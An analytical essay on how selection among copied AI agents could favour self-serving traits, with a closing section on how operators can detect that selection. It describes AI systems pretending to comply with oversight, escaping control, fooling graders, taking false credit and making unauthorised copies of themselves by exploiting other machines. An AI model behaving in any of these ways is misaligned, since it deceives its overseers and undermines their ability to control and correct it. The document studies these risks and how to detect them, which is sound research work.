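A lineage that makes people richer or more numerous gives them more to spend on AI, but if they spend it on all lineages alike, competitors benefit equally without contributing. This is the public goods game again, and at s = 0.5 selection favours no alignment at all. For alignment to be favoured, people have to reward the lineage that helped, which they can also do in normal times with extra compute or money. If a reward adds a fraction B to an instance's normal number of copies, full alignment wins when (2s − 1)B is at least c, a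 condition that resembles Hamilton's rule.

Choosing which AI systems to restore based on how they behaved is itself a public good. People who check a system's past behavior before helping to restore it spend time and money, while everyone may benefit from the resulting service. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, and in their model the people who check die out if the benefits are fully shared.

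If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once it is common. In the worked case, where those who check are always right and everyone else chooses at random, more than 71% of people must check before selection favours any alignment. Above that level, more checking brings more alignment, which makes checking more worthwhile. Human genetic evolution is far too slow to matter here, but institutions face a similar problem. A firm that pays for careful evaluations can lose business to one that relies on evaluations done by others.

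### Penalties and what follows them

Before any failure occurs, people can also reduce how many copies self-directed instances leave. In an example from Lo and Zhao, an instance loses 10% of its copies by complying honestly, 15% by pretending to comply, and 20% by escaping human control. Evaluators misjudge honestly compliant and openly self-directed instances 10% of the time, but they always misjudge those that pretend to comply.

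If the penalty removes 10% of an instance's copies, open self-direction still leaves the most copies. At 30%, honest compliance does best, with 87.3% of the maximum number of copies against 85% for pretence. At 90%, pretence does best, because wrongful penalties have reduced compliant instances to 81.9%. Compliance does best only for penalties between about 12% and 56%. The upper limit depends on how often evaluators wrongly penalize compliant instances. If they did so 5% of the time instead of 10%, there would be no upper limit in this example.

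Once the penalties end, the population moves towards whatever the remaining incentives favour. If alignment reduces reproductive success by 5% per generation and people restore aligned and self-directed instances equally, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 normal generations. Control can have a lasting effect if it has eliminated the self-directed variants. The population then settles on the least aligned variant left, until a less aligned one appears.

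The aligned share can also erode slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people went on favouring aligned instances after control ended. The aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, but its long-run level was between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to that level. Even at four generations a year, that is at least 150 years, so a population could look stably aligned long after the incentives had changed.

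### Task success against rules of conduct

*Alignment by Socialization*, by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, applies the same reasoning to agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy in the lineage. Copies that made the other choice leave no offspring.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reward. But a lineage of such copies lasts only five generations on average, because it loses every copy in the first generation that rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule, even though each copy then has only a 68% chance of reward. But in a sandbox that rewards only the task, the lineage that always chooses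 the task grows fastest. Selection in the sandbox therefore favours a lineage that would die out after deployment, as soon as the environment rewarded the rule.

Agents that learn from experience can avoid this, but later experience can undo what they learned. The paper considers agents that count how often each choice has earned a reward in a given situation and choose accordingly. After 100 experiences in which only obeying the rule paid, it takes another 100 in a sandbox before half the copies break the rule. But if someone checks one copy after each sandbox experience, they are more likely than not to have seen a violation by the 12th check. With ten times as much experience of the rule, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 37. An agent that gives recent experience much more weight can lose the habit within seven sandbox experiences, however long it had obeyed the rule before.

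Removing every copy after one violation, instead of only the violators, changes which agents survive. Suppose people never approve of a certain action, and an agent starts out as reluctant to take it as if it had already seen 10,000 cases in which the action was wrong. A single copy gets through 139 opportunities without a violation 98.6% of the time, but all 100 copies in a deployment get through 139 each only 25% of the time. Removing all the copies together therefore favours agents with an absolute prohibition on the action. But if people want the action 5% of the time, and remove copies that refuse it then, a lineage with the prohibition lasts only 20 opportunities on average.

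### How far the assumptions hold

Both models assume that each instance has one parent and that lineages keep their inherited behaviour separate. Merging and shared memory violate these assumptions, since either can carry a self-directed habit into an aligned lineage. Inherited learning also speeds up adaptation. Lo and Zhao show in their companion paper that when learning is effective enough, agents adapt even faster by searching among variants of themselves. Alignment left over from a period of control could therefore disappear much sooner than the simulations suggest.

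The models also treat a lineage as a continuum, so a 20% share is always exactly 20%. But if a lineage has ten instances that each act in the aligned way with probability 0.2, there is an 11% chance that none of them does so when a failure comes. If targeting were perfect and the lineage could not restore itself, it would then die out.

A more serious problem is that the insurance works only if instances of one lineage act independently, and copies with the same weights and prompt may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao work out this case and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. For p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, their formula implies that the incentive sustains alignment only if self-restoration is at most about 0.006 of human capacity, compared with 0.20 when instances act independently.

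The result for tasks and rules is similarly sensitive. In the example with 80% and 20%, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80% to 88% if the rewarded choice is the same for all copies only half the time and is set independently for each copy otherwise. If copies that break the rule still leave a fifth of the usual number of offspring, the best policy is to always choose the task.

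The restoration model represents human behaviour with three numbers: the accuracy of targeting, the capacity to restore instances and the size of any reward in normal times. Nobody has measured these, or how often failures occur that would destroy a lineage without help. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Assuming no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times, selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of the combinations, compared with 36.4% when the reward was 20%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities of what will happen, but they suggest that rewards in normal times matter a great deal.

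Such rewards also look more realistic than selective restoration. After a power cut, the company would probably restart all twenty agents from backup without checking how each had behaved, which amounts to s = 0.5. But it already decides every week which agents get more compute. If those decisions were right 95% of the time, a reward of about 11% would offset a 10% disadvantage from alignment, even without a failure.

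## The dispute over whether AI copying will become natural selection

People at the company still decide every Friday which agents to copy, but researchers disagree about how much protection that gives. Some expect competition between developers to produce selfish AI even while people make those decisions. Others compare developers to animal breeders and think the evolutionary danger begins only if AI systems start reproducing outside human control.

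### The argument from competition

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour AI systems that act against human interests. Two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), set out his argument in order to dispute it. It has three premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ, people copy some more than others, and new systems keep features of old ones.
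2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where helpers get something back, and these are unlikely to hold between people and AI that surpasses them at everything.
3. Competition stops people from steering the process. To beat their rivals, companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more autonomy.

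Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. For example, an agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it earns more when breaking the law is profitable.

The company's twenty agents already satisfy the first premise, but so did Muir's hens, which became less deadly to one another.

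The second premise is too broad. The textbook *AI Safety Book* argues that selection on information has no counterpart to altruism between relatives. But the genomes of Waibel's simulated robots were also just information, and helping evolved among them whenever relatedness was high enough. Agents copied from one checkpoint could evolve to help each other in the same way. That would not protect people, who are not copies of the checkpoint, and people might find it harder to compete with a lineage whose members cooperate well. So most of the dispute is about the third premise.

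### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through the argument. The conditions cover both a farmer's breeding programme and a wild population. However, the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where selection is *blind*, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

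To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects:

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of each change | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
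| What selects | Survival and reproduction without a chooser | Developers, buyers and regulators |

They give the last row the most weight. A population is *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and it *goes feral* if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

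However, a less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages, but so does a breeder's selection. In the earlier example with shared memory, the note to skip the checks spread even though the engineers selected against it. Domesticated AI could also be dangerous. An army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

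### Whether selecting for ability weakens control

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026) but find it less reassuring. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment. The company's Friday script is a breeder scenario and Tierra is an ecosystem scenario, although Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer.

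Some systems are hard to classify. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is becoming more like an ecosystem, because its agents modify themselves without a fixed end point. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. People did set the criteria, but one agent in that project got a perfect score by fooling its checker, so setting the criteria did not ensure that the winners had the intended trait.

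Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication mainly because of the trait under selection. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect the farmer's control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people's control over AI depends on their being better than it at some cognitive tasks. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release for the paper, says that such selection will make AI both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

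This claim requires a positive covariance between ability and a tendency to evade control. Without one, under the Lande–Arnold equations from the section on copying by score, selection on ability would not increase evasion. Suppose each trait has an inherited variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. If selection on ability has a strength of 0.2, evasion rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per round, though nobody selects for it. Developers can stop the rise by selecting against evasion with a strength of 0.1, but ability then improves by 0.15 per round instead of 0.2. A developer that took this precaution would fall behind one that didn't, which is the sort of pressure Hendrycks has in mind.

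Boudry thinks the link between ability and evading control is weak. Developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. But skill at chess does not help a program get around restrictions. The skills an agent uses to write and test software can also help it find flaws in a grader, as one of DeepMind's mathematics agents did. Boudry's better point is that an agent able to evade control does not necessarily tend to do so. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that selection can greatly change an unselected trait within 25 rounds, but nobody has measured the covariance between ability and evasion in a population of copied agents.

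Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This happened in the example with 100 agents, where the variant that the weekly check could not detect kept growing. Boudry accepts the point for feral AI but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. However, he and Friederich note in their paper that most computer viruses have no source of heritable variation, which weakens the comparison. Antivirus software has therefore mainly had to keep up with human programmers, so its record is weak evidence of how an arms race with evolving programs would go.

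### Whether a market acts like a breeder

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues say that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, a downstream platform for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attack.

Boudry sees the many selectors of AI as breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. He thinks varied preferences even make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dogs became many breeds.

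Both descriptions can be true of the same market, because each buyer may choose with foresight while nobody controls the combined result. In the simulation with 512 users, users copied others who were doing well, and exploitative agents still took over the public goods game in large groups. Differences among buyers don't prevent this if the buyers share one preference. For example, a bank and a games studio want different agents, but both may prefer one that finishes sooner by using more than its share of a common service.

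Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce results nobody intended, but argue that it need not make products more dangerous. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over the decades. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators impose standards, and courts make companies pay. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

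These examples show that selection by many buyers can favour safety when people can see the harm and the company responsible pays for it. But an agent that quietly degrades a shared service mostly harms strangers, and its owner may never find out. Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between AI and older technologies: nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list, and engineers understand reactors much better than neural networks. They still expect testing and regulation to put many pressures on AI, none of which favours selfishness. That seems plausible for harms that tests can find, but it is a prediction about future regulation and doesn't follow from the comparison with breeding.

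### What counts as selfish

The *AI Safety Book* defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. Boudry and Friederich define it more narrowly. They would call an AI system selfish if it understood its own situation and its unconditional goals included its continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, regardless of what its designers wanted.

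The terse prompts that spread in the arithmetic market were selfish only in the broad sense, and no experiment described so far has tested whether selection gives language-model agents a drive for self-preservation. The experiments therefore support Hendrycks's premise about competition only if "selfish" is meant broadly, but what he says about AI seizing power depends on something closer to the narrow sense.

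Boudry objects to the broad usage, arguing that it is simpler to say people like fluffy dogs than to say poodle genes manipulate people into breeding more poodles. Müller and colleagues ask in turn who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry sees this as a familiar worry about addiction, caused by human profit-seeking.

Answering that question would not settle how much harm AI can do. Ramsey and Tao argue in *Philosophy of Science* (2026) that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous. The press release for *Evolvable AI* gives the related example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The release also says that an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources people need.

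*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive. It warns about flattery, because an AI that always agrees can push people with unrealistic beliefs further towards extremes. But human selection can itself produce this harm. If users prefer an assistant that confirms their mistakes, it spreads even under complete human control and leaves them worse off.

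### Deception under human control

Selfish AI might hide its motives to avoid removal. Boudry and Friederich think this argument may be circular, because an agent that hides selfish motives to survive must already be selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to become gradually more selfish over many generations without the designers responding effectively.

Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives, whereas a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if they fool predators. That may be right for a chatbot whose conversations don't affect later versions, but it is wrong for agents that a script copies according to their scores, because an agent that misleads the scorer gets more copies. H59, a heuristic in EURISKO, gained priority by taking false credit, although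 it had no motive to deceive. Selection for misleading behaviour can therefore begin without selfishness in the narrow sense, so the argument for it is not circular.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion for a population that people fully control. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and people set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. Because designs keep changing and never repeat, Harris represents them as an endlessly branching tree.

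In this model, a program's long-term success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 2. After three rounds, A's lineage has grown by a factor of 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, and B's by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

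Average fitness in the model does not have to rise, since programs might design worse and worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants never change.

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of ability and success at deceiving the human evaluators. If ability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3, an honest program can reach 10 and one that also deceives can reach 13. Evolution then favours both, so deception can spread while the programs become more useful. The result depends on adding the two. If evaluators caught most deception and penalised it by more than it earned, honest programs would do better. Harris suggests making reproduction depend on objective criteria instead of human judgement,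 which would help only where the objective test has no exploitable flaw. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and changes to their designs in response to how people behave.

Boudry thinks developers catch enough misbehaviour. When a model appears to deceive, they retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases, and newer models do better on alignment tests. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can evaluate complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but the agent would fail this way about 100 times in a million tasks once in use.

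Boudry responds that breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They did, but the results could be dangerous. He and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Farmers could discard a bad variety, but this is less certain to work with software that can copy itself.

### Models that copy themselves

Evaluators have already seen AI systems copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Pan and colleagues that systems built on language models replicated without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 report by Air and colleagues that models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues also cite Anthropic's assessment of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the relevant skills are improving quickly.

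They write that this self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The models acquired the ability from training, not from competition among earlier generations of self-copying models. Exact copies of a weight file also lack the variation that selection needs. For natural selection to begin, the copies would have to keep copying themselves and develop heritable differences that affect how many copies they leave.

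They would also have to replace themselves faster than people removed them. Suppose each copy tries to establish itself on three other computers before somebody deletes it, and one attempt in five succeeds. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.6 successors, so the lineage dies out after an average of 2.5 copies, including the first. If an inherited change doubled the success rate, each copy would leave an average of 1.2 successors and the lineage could grow, although it would still have a 56% chance of dying out. A small improvement can therefore turn a harmless escape into a lasting population, and trying to remove that population would favour the variants that were hardest to find.

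A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* argues that the line between domesticated and feral AI has already collapsed. The commenter says agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and set up many short-lived environments to avoid detection. That would be a serious loss of control, but the comment gives no sign that the agents' differences were heritable or that some agents left more successors than others.

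Boudry expects dangerous drives to take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. This may be true of a coherent drive for self-preservation, but simpler harmful traits, such as parasitism in Tierra, can evolve much faster. Feral AI would also start with traits that people had selected, and a reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes that feral dogs still wag their tails. How long such traits last depends on whether they remain useful. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment lost its advantage once instances could restore themselves well enough without people.

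Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close the danger is and how much to give up to prevent it. Müller and colleagues say regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and want replication kept under central human control. Boudry replies that this kind of precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries rejected nuclear power.

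A regulator would also need to know when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction will be hard to use without measurable limits. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot evolve alone might evolve once other software copies, changes and tests it.

### AI as part of a new individual

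Everyone in this exchange treats people and AI as separate populations. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey considers whether they could become parts of one evolving individual, as once-independent organisms have. He argues that this would require children to inherit their parents' interactions with AI, for instance by receiving a device with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Selection could then favour some combinations of person and AI over others.

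*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. A central AI that did not replicate could influence human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. Composite lineages of people and AI could form if replicating AI partnered with people, or if families passed AI on as part of how their children develop. A shared reproductive fate would give both partners a common interest, much as team scoring does for agents. But a human generation lasts decades and people now replace AI models within months, which leaves little time for such a partnership to be inherited.

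## How to detect selection for self-serving traits

Much of the dispute over evolving AI concerns quantities that nobody has measured, such as how closely ability goes together with evading control. But a company can measure selection among its own agents. For the twenty coding agents, this mostly takes complete records. For every agent, the company should write down:

- which agent it came from, including any agent merged into it and any whose outputs it trained on
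- what changed in the copying, such as an edited prompt, new notes or retrained weights
- what it used, in computing time, money and tasks from the bug queue
- what it contributed to others, for instance how many returning bugs its checks stopped
- how many copies it left
- why the company retired it, whether for a low score, a failed check, a crash or a budget cut

An agent's contribution to others is the hardest of these to measure. Automatic logs of which agent's check caught each bug are more reliable than the agents' own reports. In EURISKO, the heuristic H59 rose in rating by taking credit for discoveries it hadn't made. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), expects similar false claims if developers reward each agent for its apparent share of a group's success.

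### Computing selection from the records

The Price equation separates selection from changes made during copying. Suppose six of the agents form a pool. Every Friday a model rewords the prompts of the agents chosen for copying, and only the reworded copies run the following week.

| Agent | Copies left | Checks skipped by the agent | Checks skipped by its copies | Agent's hours per fix | Its copies' hours per fix |
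|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 35% | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 20% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 40% | 40% | 6 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 0% | – | 4 | – |
| F | 0 | 30% | – | 4 | – |
| Average | 1 | 30% | 40% | 4 | 5 |

The averages for the copies count every copy once, so A's and B's columns count double. Both traits rose. The covariance between copies left and skipped checks is

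(1 × 30 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−10) + 0 × 10 + (−1) × (−30) + (−1) × 0) / 6 = +10 points.

The average change from parent to copy, counted once per copy, is

(2 × (−5) + 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.

All of the rise in skipping therefore came from differences in copying. For hours per fix, the covariance is (1 × (−1) + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0, and the change from parent to copy is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 6 = +1 hour. Agents that took longer left no more copies than others, but every copy took an hour longer than its parent. The engineers should look at the rewording instruction, since the scoring did not cause the increase in hours.

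Harris derives the same split by calculating an average after selection but before mutation. Here that average is 40% for skipped checks and 4 hours for time per fix.

The company has to keep the records of agents that left no copies. If it deleted the records of E and F, the same calculation on the remaining four agents would give only 2.5 points of selection for skipping.

Six agents in one week are weak evidence. There are 90 ways to give two copies to two of the agents, one to two others and none to the rest, and 7 of them produce a covariance of 10 or more, so chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. A covariance also doesn't show that skipping checks caused the extra copies. Agents that skip checks may also write shorter fixes, and the script may be copying them for that instead.

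### A parallel run with random copying

The company could run a second pool on the same bugs, with the same rewording and the same number of replacements, but choose at random which agents to copy and which to retire. Any change in this pool is due to rewording or chance. Both pools can work on old bugs, so that poor fixes don't reach customers.

Pilgrim and colleagues used such a control in their markets and treated each run as a single observation because agents within a run are related. One pool of each kind therefore gives only one observation per kind. With three runs of each kind, the two sets would separate completely by chance, in either direction, one time in ten. With four of each, this would happen one time in 35.

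They also corrected for the number of comparisons. The rise in accuracy in their control had a p-value of 0.039 before correction, which many researchers would call significant, but 0.117 after correction for all twelve tests. If selection affected none of the 40 traits a company tracked, the company would still expect two false alarms each time it tested them at the usual 5% threshold without correction.

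### Adding a rare variant

If the records suggest that agents that skip checks are copied more often, the engineers can put one such agent into a pool with nineteen that don't skip them. They run the pool for a week under the usual copying rule, count the agent's copies, reset the pool and repeat. If the agent leaves more than one copy on average, agents that skip checks increase in number when they are rare.

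A single trial provides almost no evidence, because under the Friday rule even an ordinary agent leaves two copies a quarter of the time and none another quarter. A variant with a true fitness of 1.3 would need about 22 trials for its measured fitness to be, on average, two standard errors above 1. A variant with a true fitness of 1.08 would need about 310.

A variant that fails when rare may still spread once it is common. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies how large a committed group of agents must be to replace an established convention. The required share depended on the model, the two conventions and the size of the population, and in small populations it could vary a lot from run to run. Those agents changed their conventions by interacting, and nobody copied the successful agents, but the donor game may have a similar threshold. The engineers should also start some trials with five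 or ten copies of the variant.

### Old and new agents under equal conditions

If the company stores a few agents every month, it can later run January's agents and June's on the same bugs with the same compute. It should also use the same harness, because a model can act differently in different harnesses. The number of tasks behind each score matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* points out that with few games per generation, some agents score well because they landed in a good group, and selection between groups acts on this variation. Playing more games per generation averages out the variation.

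The engineers need to test old and new agents both in mixed pools and in separate ones. In the public goods example, a new agent that had stopped contributing would outscore each of the nineteen old ones in a mixed pool and look like an improvement, but a pool of twenty new agents would earn less than a pool of twenty old ones.

### Group output against individual scores

A company with several pools can look for the same pattern in its ordinary records. If a trait is self-serving, agents with it will score higher than their neighbours in the same pool, but pools with more of these agents will produce less.

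Group output needs its own measure, such as the number of bugs that stay fixed for a month, because adding up the twenty individual scores would carry over any errors in them.

Family trees can also reveal a conflict between individual and group. *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025) tests a method for finding changes that turn up more often than expected by chance but whose descendants form smaller, shorter-lived branches. In simulations where the right answer was known, the method detected traits that changed fitness by 30% but not those that changed it by 10%, so it would probably miss many of the variants discussed here.

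Developers rarely publish tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson looked at system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and found only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5's multi-agent ability.

### How many agents to check

The company can inspect all twenty agents, but a firm with 20,000 has to sample them. If 1% of agents carry a variant, a randomly chosen agent has a 99% chance of not carrying it. The chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only 0.1% of agents carry the variant, it takes about 3,000 checks to bring the chance of missing it down to the same 5%.

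This assumes that a check always detects the variant in an agent that has it. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks miss the variant 22% of the time. The checks must also cover different agents, because ten checks on each of 30 agents miss the variant 74% of the time.

Repeating the sample makes the variant much harder to miss. If it grows from 1% to 1.1% in a week, two weekly samples of 300 will both miss it only about 0.2% of the time, provided the check can recognise it.

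### Behaviour that depends on population size

Even a large sample can mislead if the company tests its agents in groups of the wrong size. In a study by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, copies of one model settled on different outcomes depending on how many there were (Quadir, City St George's, University of London release, August 2026). The study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), later appeared in *PNAS*.

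The agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five interactions, and it had no information that it belonged to a larger group. Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Each population consisted of copies of a single model.

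The simulations of up to a million agents used a record of how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of smaller runs that called the models directly.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but as the population grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size also reversed the outcome in one case, where individual Llama agents and small groups preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle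 on "gay".

A developer who tested those Llama agents alone or in fours would have predicted the wrong outcome for a group of twenty. The company should therefore test its agents in groups of the size it plans to run and in several larger and smaller ones. Agents in the study weren't copied according to their success, so it doesn't show that selection reverses at six agents or any other number. The study's "bias" is a difference between what individuals prefer and what the group chooses, and it need not be harmful.

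Testing single agents can sometimes reveal such effects, although Quadir's release says that no amount of it would. Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of large groups from the responses of a single model. They had to probe it with every memory it might have in a group, whereas an ordinary test starts with an empty one. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites several other studies that predicted group outcomes this way, mostly for populations in which any agent can meet any other. Some of the agents' responses change with group size, so the probes must also vary group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) examines agents that see all their peers' opinions and stop reaching consensus in large groups, and attributes this to their limited ability to tell which opinion is more common.

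### Establishing ancestry

The company knows the parents of the agents it copied, but it may not know where an outside model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face list no parent, and that nobody verifies the parents that are listed.

Their tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of known models. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and reported no false ancestry in 107 other comparisons. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one model merged from three others in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, someone has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list for another model included a grandparent but not the true parent, the tool gave the grandparent a share of 0.44.

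Comparing weights can't detect distillation, since a student need not share any weights with its teacher. Output comparisons such as *TokenPrint* (2026) work even on models without common weights, but they can only suggest that two models are related, not prove it.

Outputs are also the only evidence when a model's weights are private. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by giving both random prompts and checking whether they produced the same next word, or piece of a word, more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. Their method doesn't show which of the two models was derived from the other.

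*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction of descent from the way fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples. Models derived from it inherit some of that increase. In 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, the paper's main method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had the training examples. It was right 56% of the time with similar examples that the models had not trained on, only slightly better than the 51% achieved by linking the models with the most similar outputs. A random guess would be right less than 17% of the time. The trees contained no merged models, and the method needs a list of all the tasks used in training.

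These figures are good enough to raise questions about an outside model, but not to replace the company's own log. A central log may not be able to track a very large population spread over many computers. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) describes an alternative in which programs inherit markers, and the markers two programs share indicate how recently their lineages separated. Discarding old markers saves space but makes the family tree less precise.

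### Telling agents apart

All twenty agents run on the same model, so knowing the model doesn't identify the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes this point about model hashes, which are short codes calculated from a model's files and are the same for every instance of a release. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every copy its own identifier and recording its parent as part of its identity.

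Many organisations lack even the basis for this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that software uses to access a service. If all twenty agents used one key, the compute bill would not show which had used the most. Separate keys would solve this, although someone could steal a key or run a second copy under it. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique unless its identity is tied to particular hardware.

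Identifying agents by their behaviour is much less reliable. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) trained a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. The agents shared a model and differed only in their system prompts. Given one pair of conversations from the same agent and one from different agents, the classifier rated the first pair as more alike 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94%. In a separate test with known prompts, accuracy was nearly 99% when one prompt was a summary of the other, but below 80% when it was a paraphrase, as with the company's reworded copies.

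Behaviour is more useful for checking that the underlying model hasn't changed. If all twenty agents start to act differently in the same week, the provider may have replaced the model under its old name, which could look like rapid evolution. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 24 models was running a coding agent from how the agent tested its changes, recovered from failures and handled conflicting instructions. The method was right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. When the tests included models the method had no reference for, its average accuracy on known and unknown models was about 80%.

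### What the records can miss

The calculations cover only the traits that the company measures. If it records skipped checks but not the length of fixes, it may attribute an advantage to skipping checks when the advantage comes from writing shorter fixes. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so the company should compare test results with records of ordinary work.

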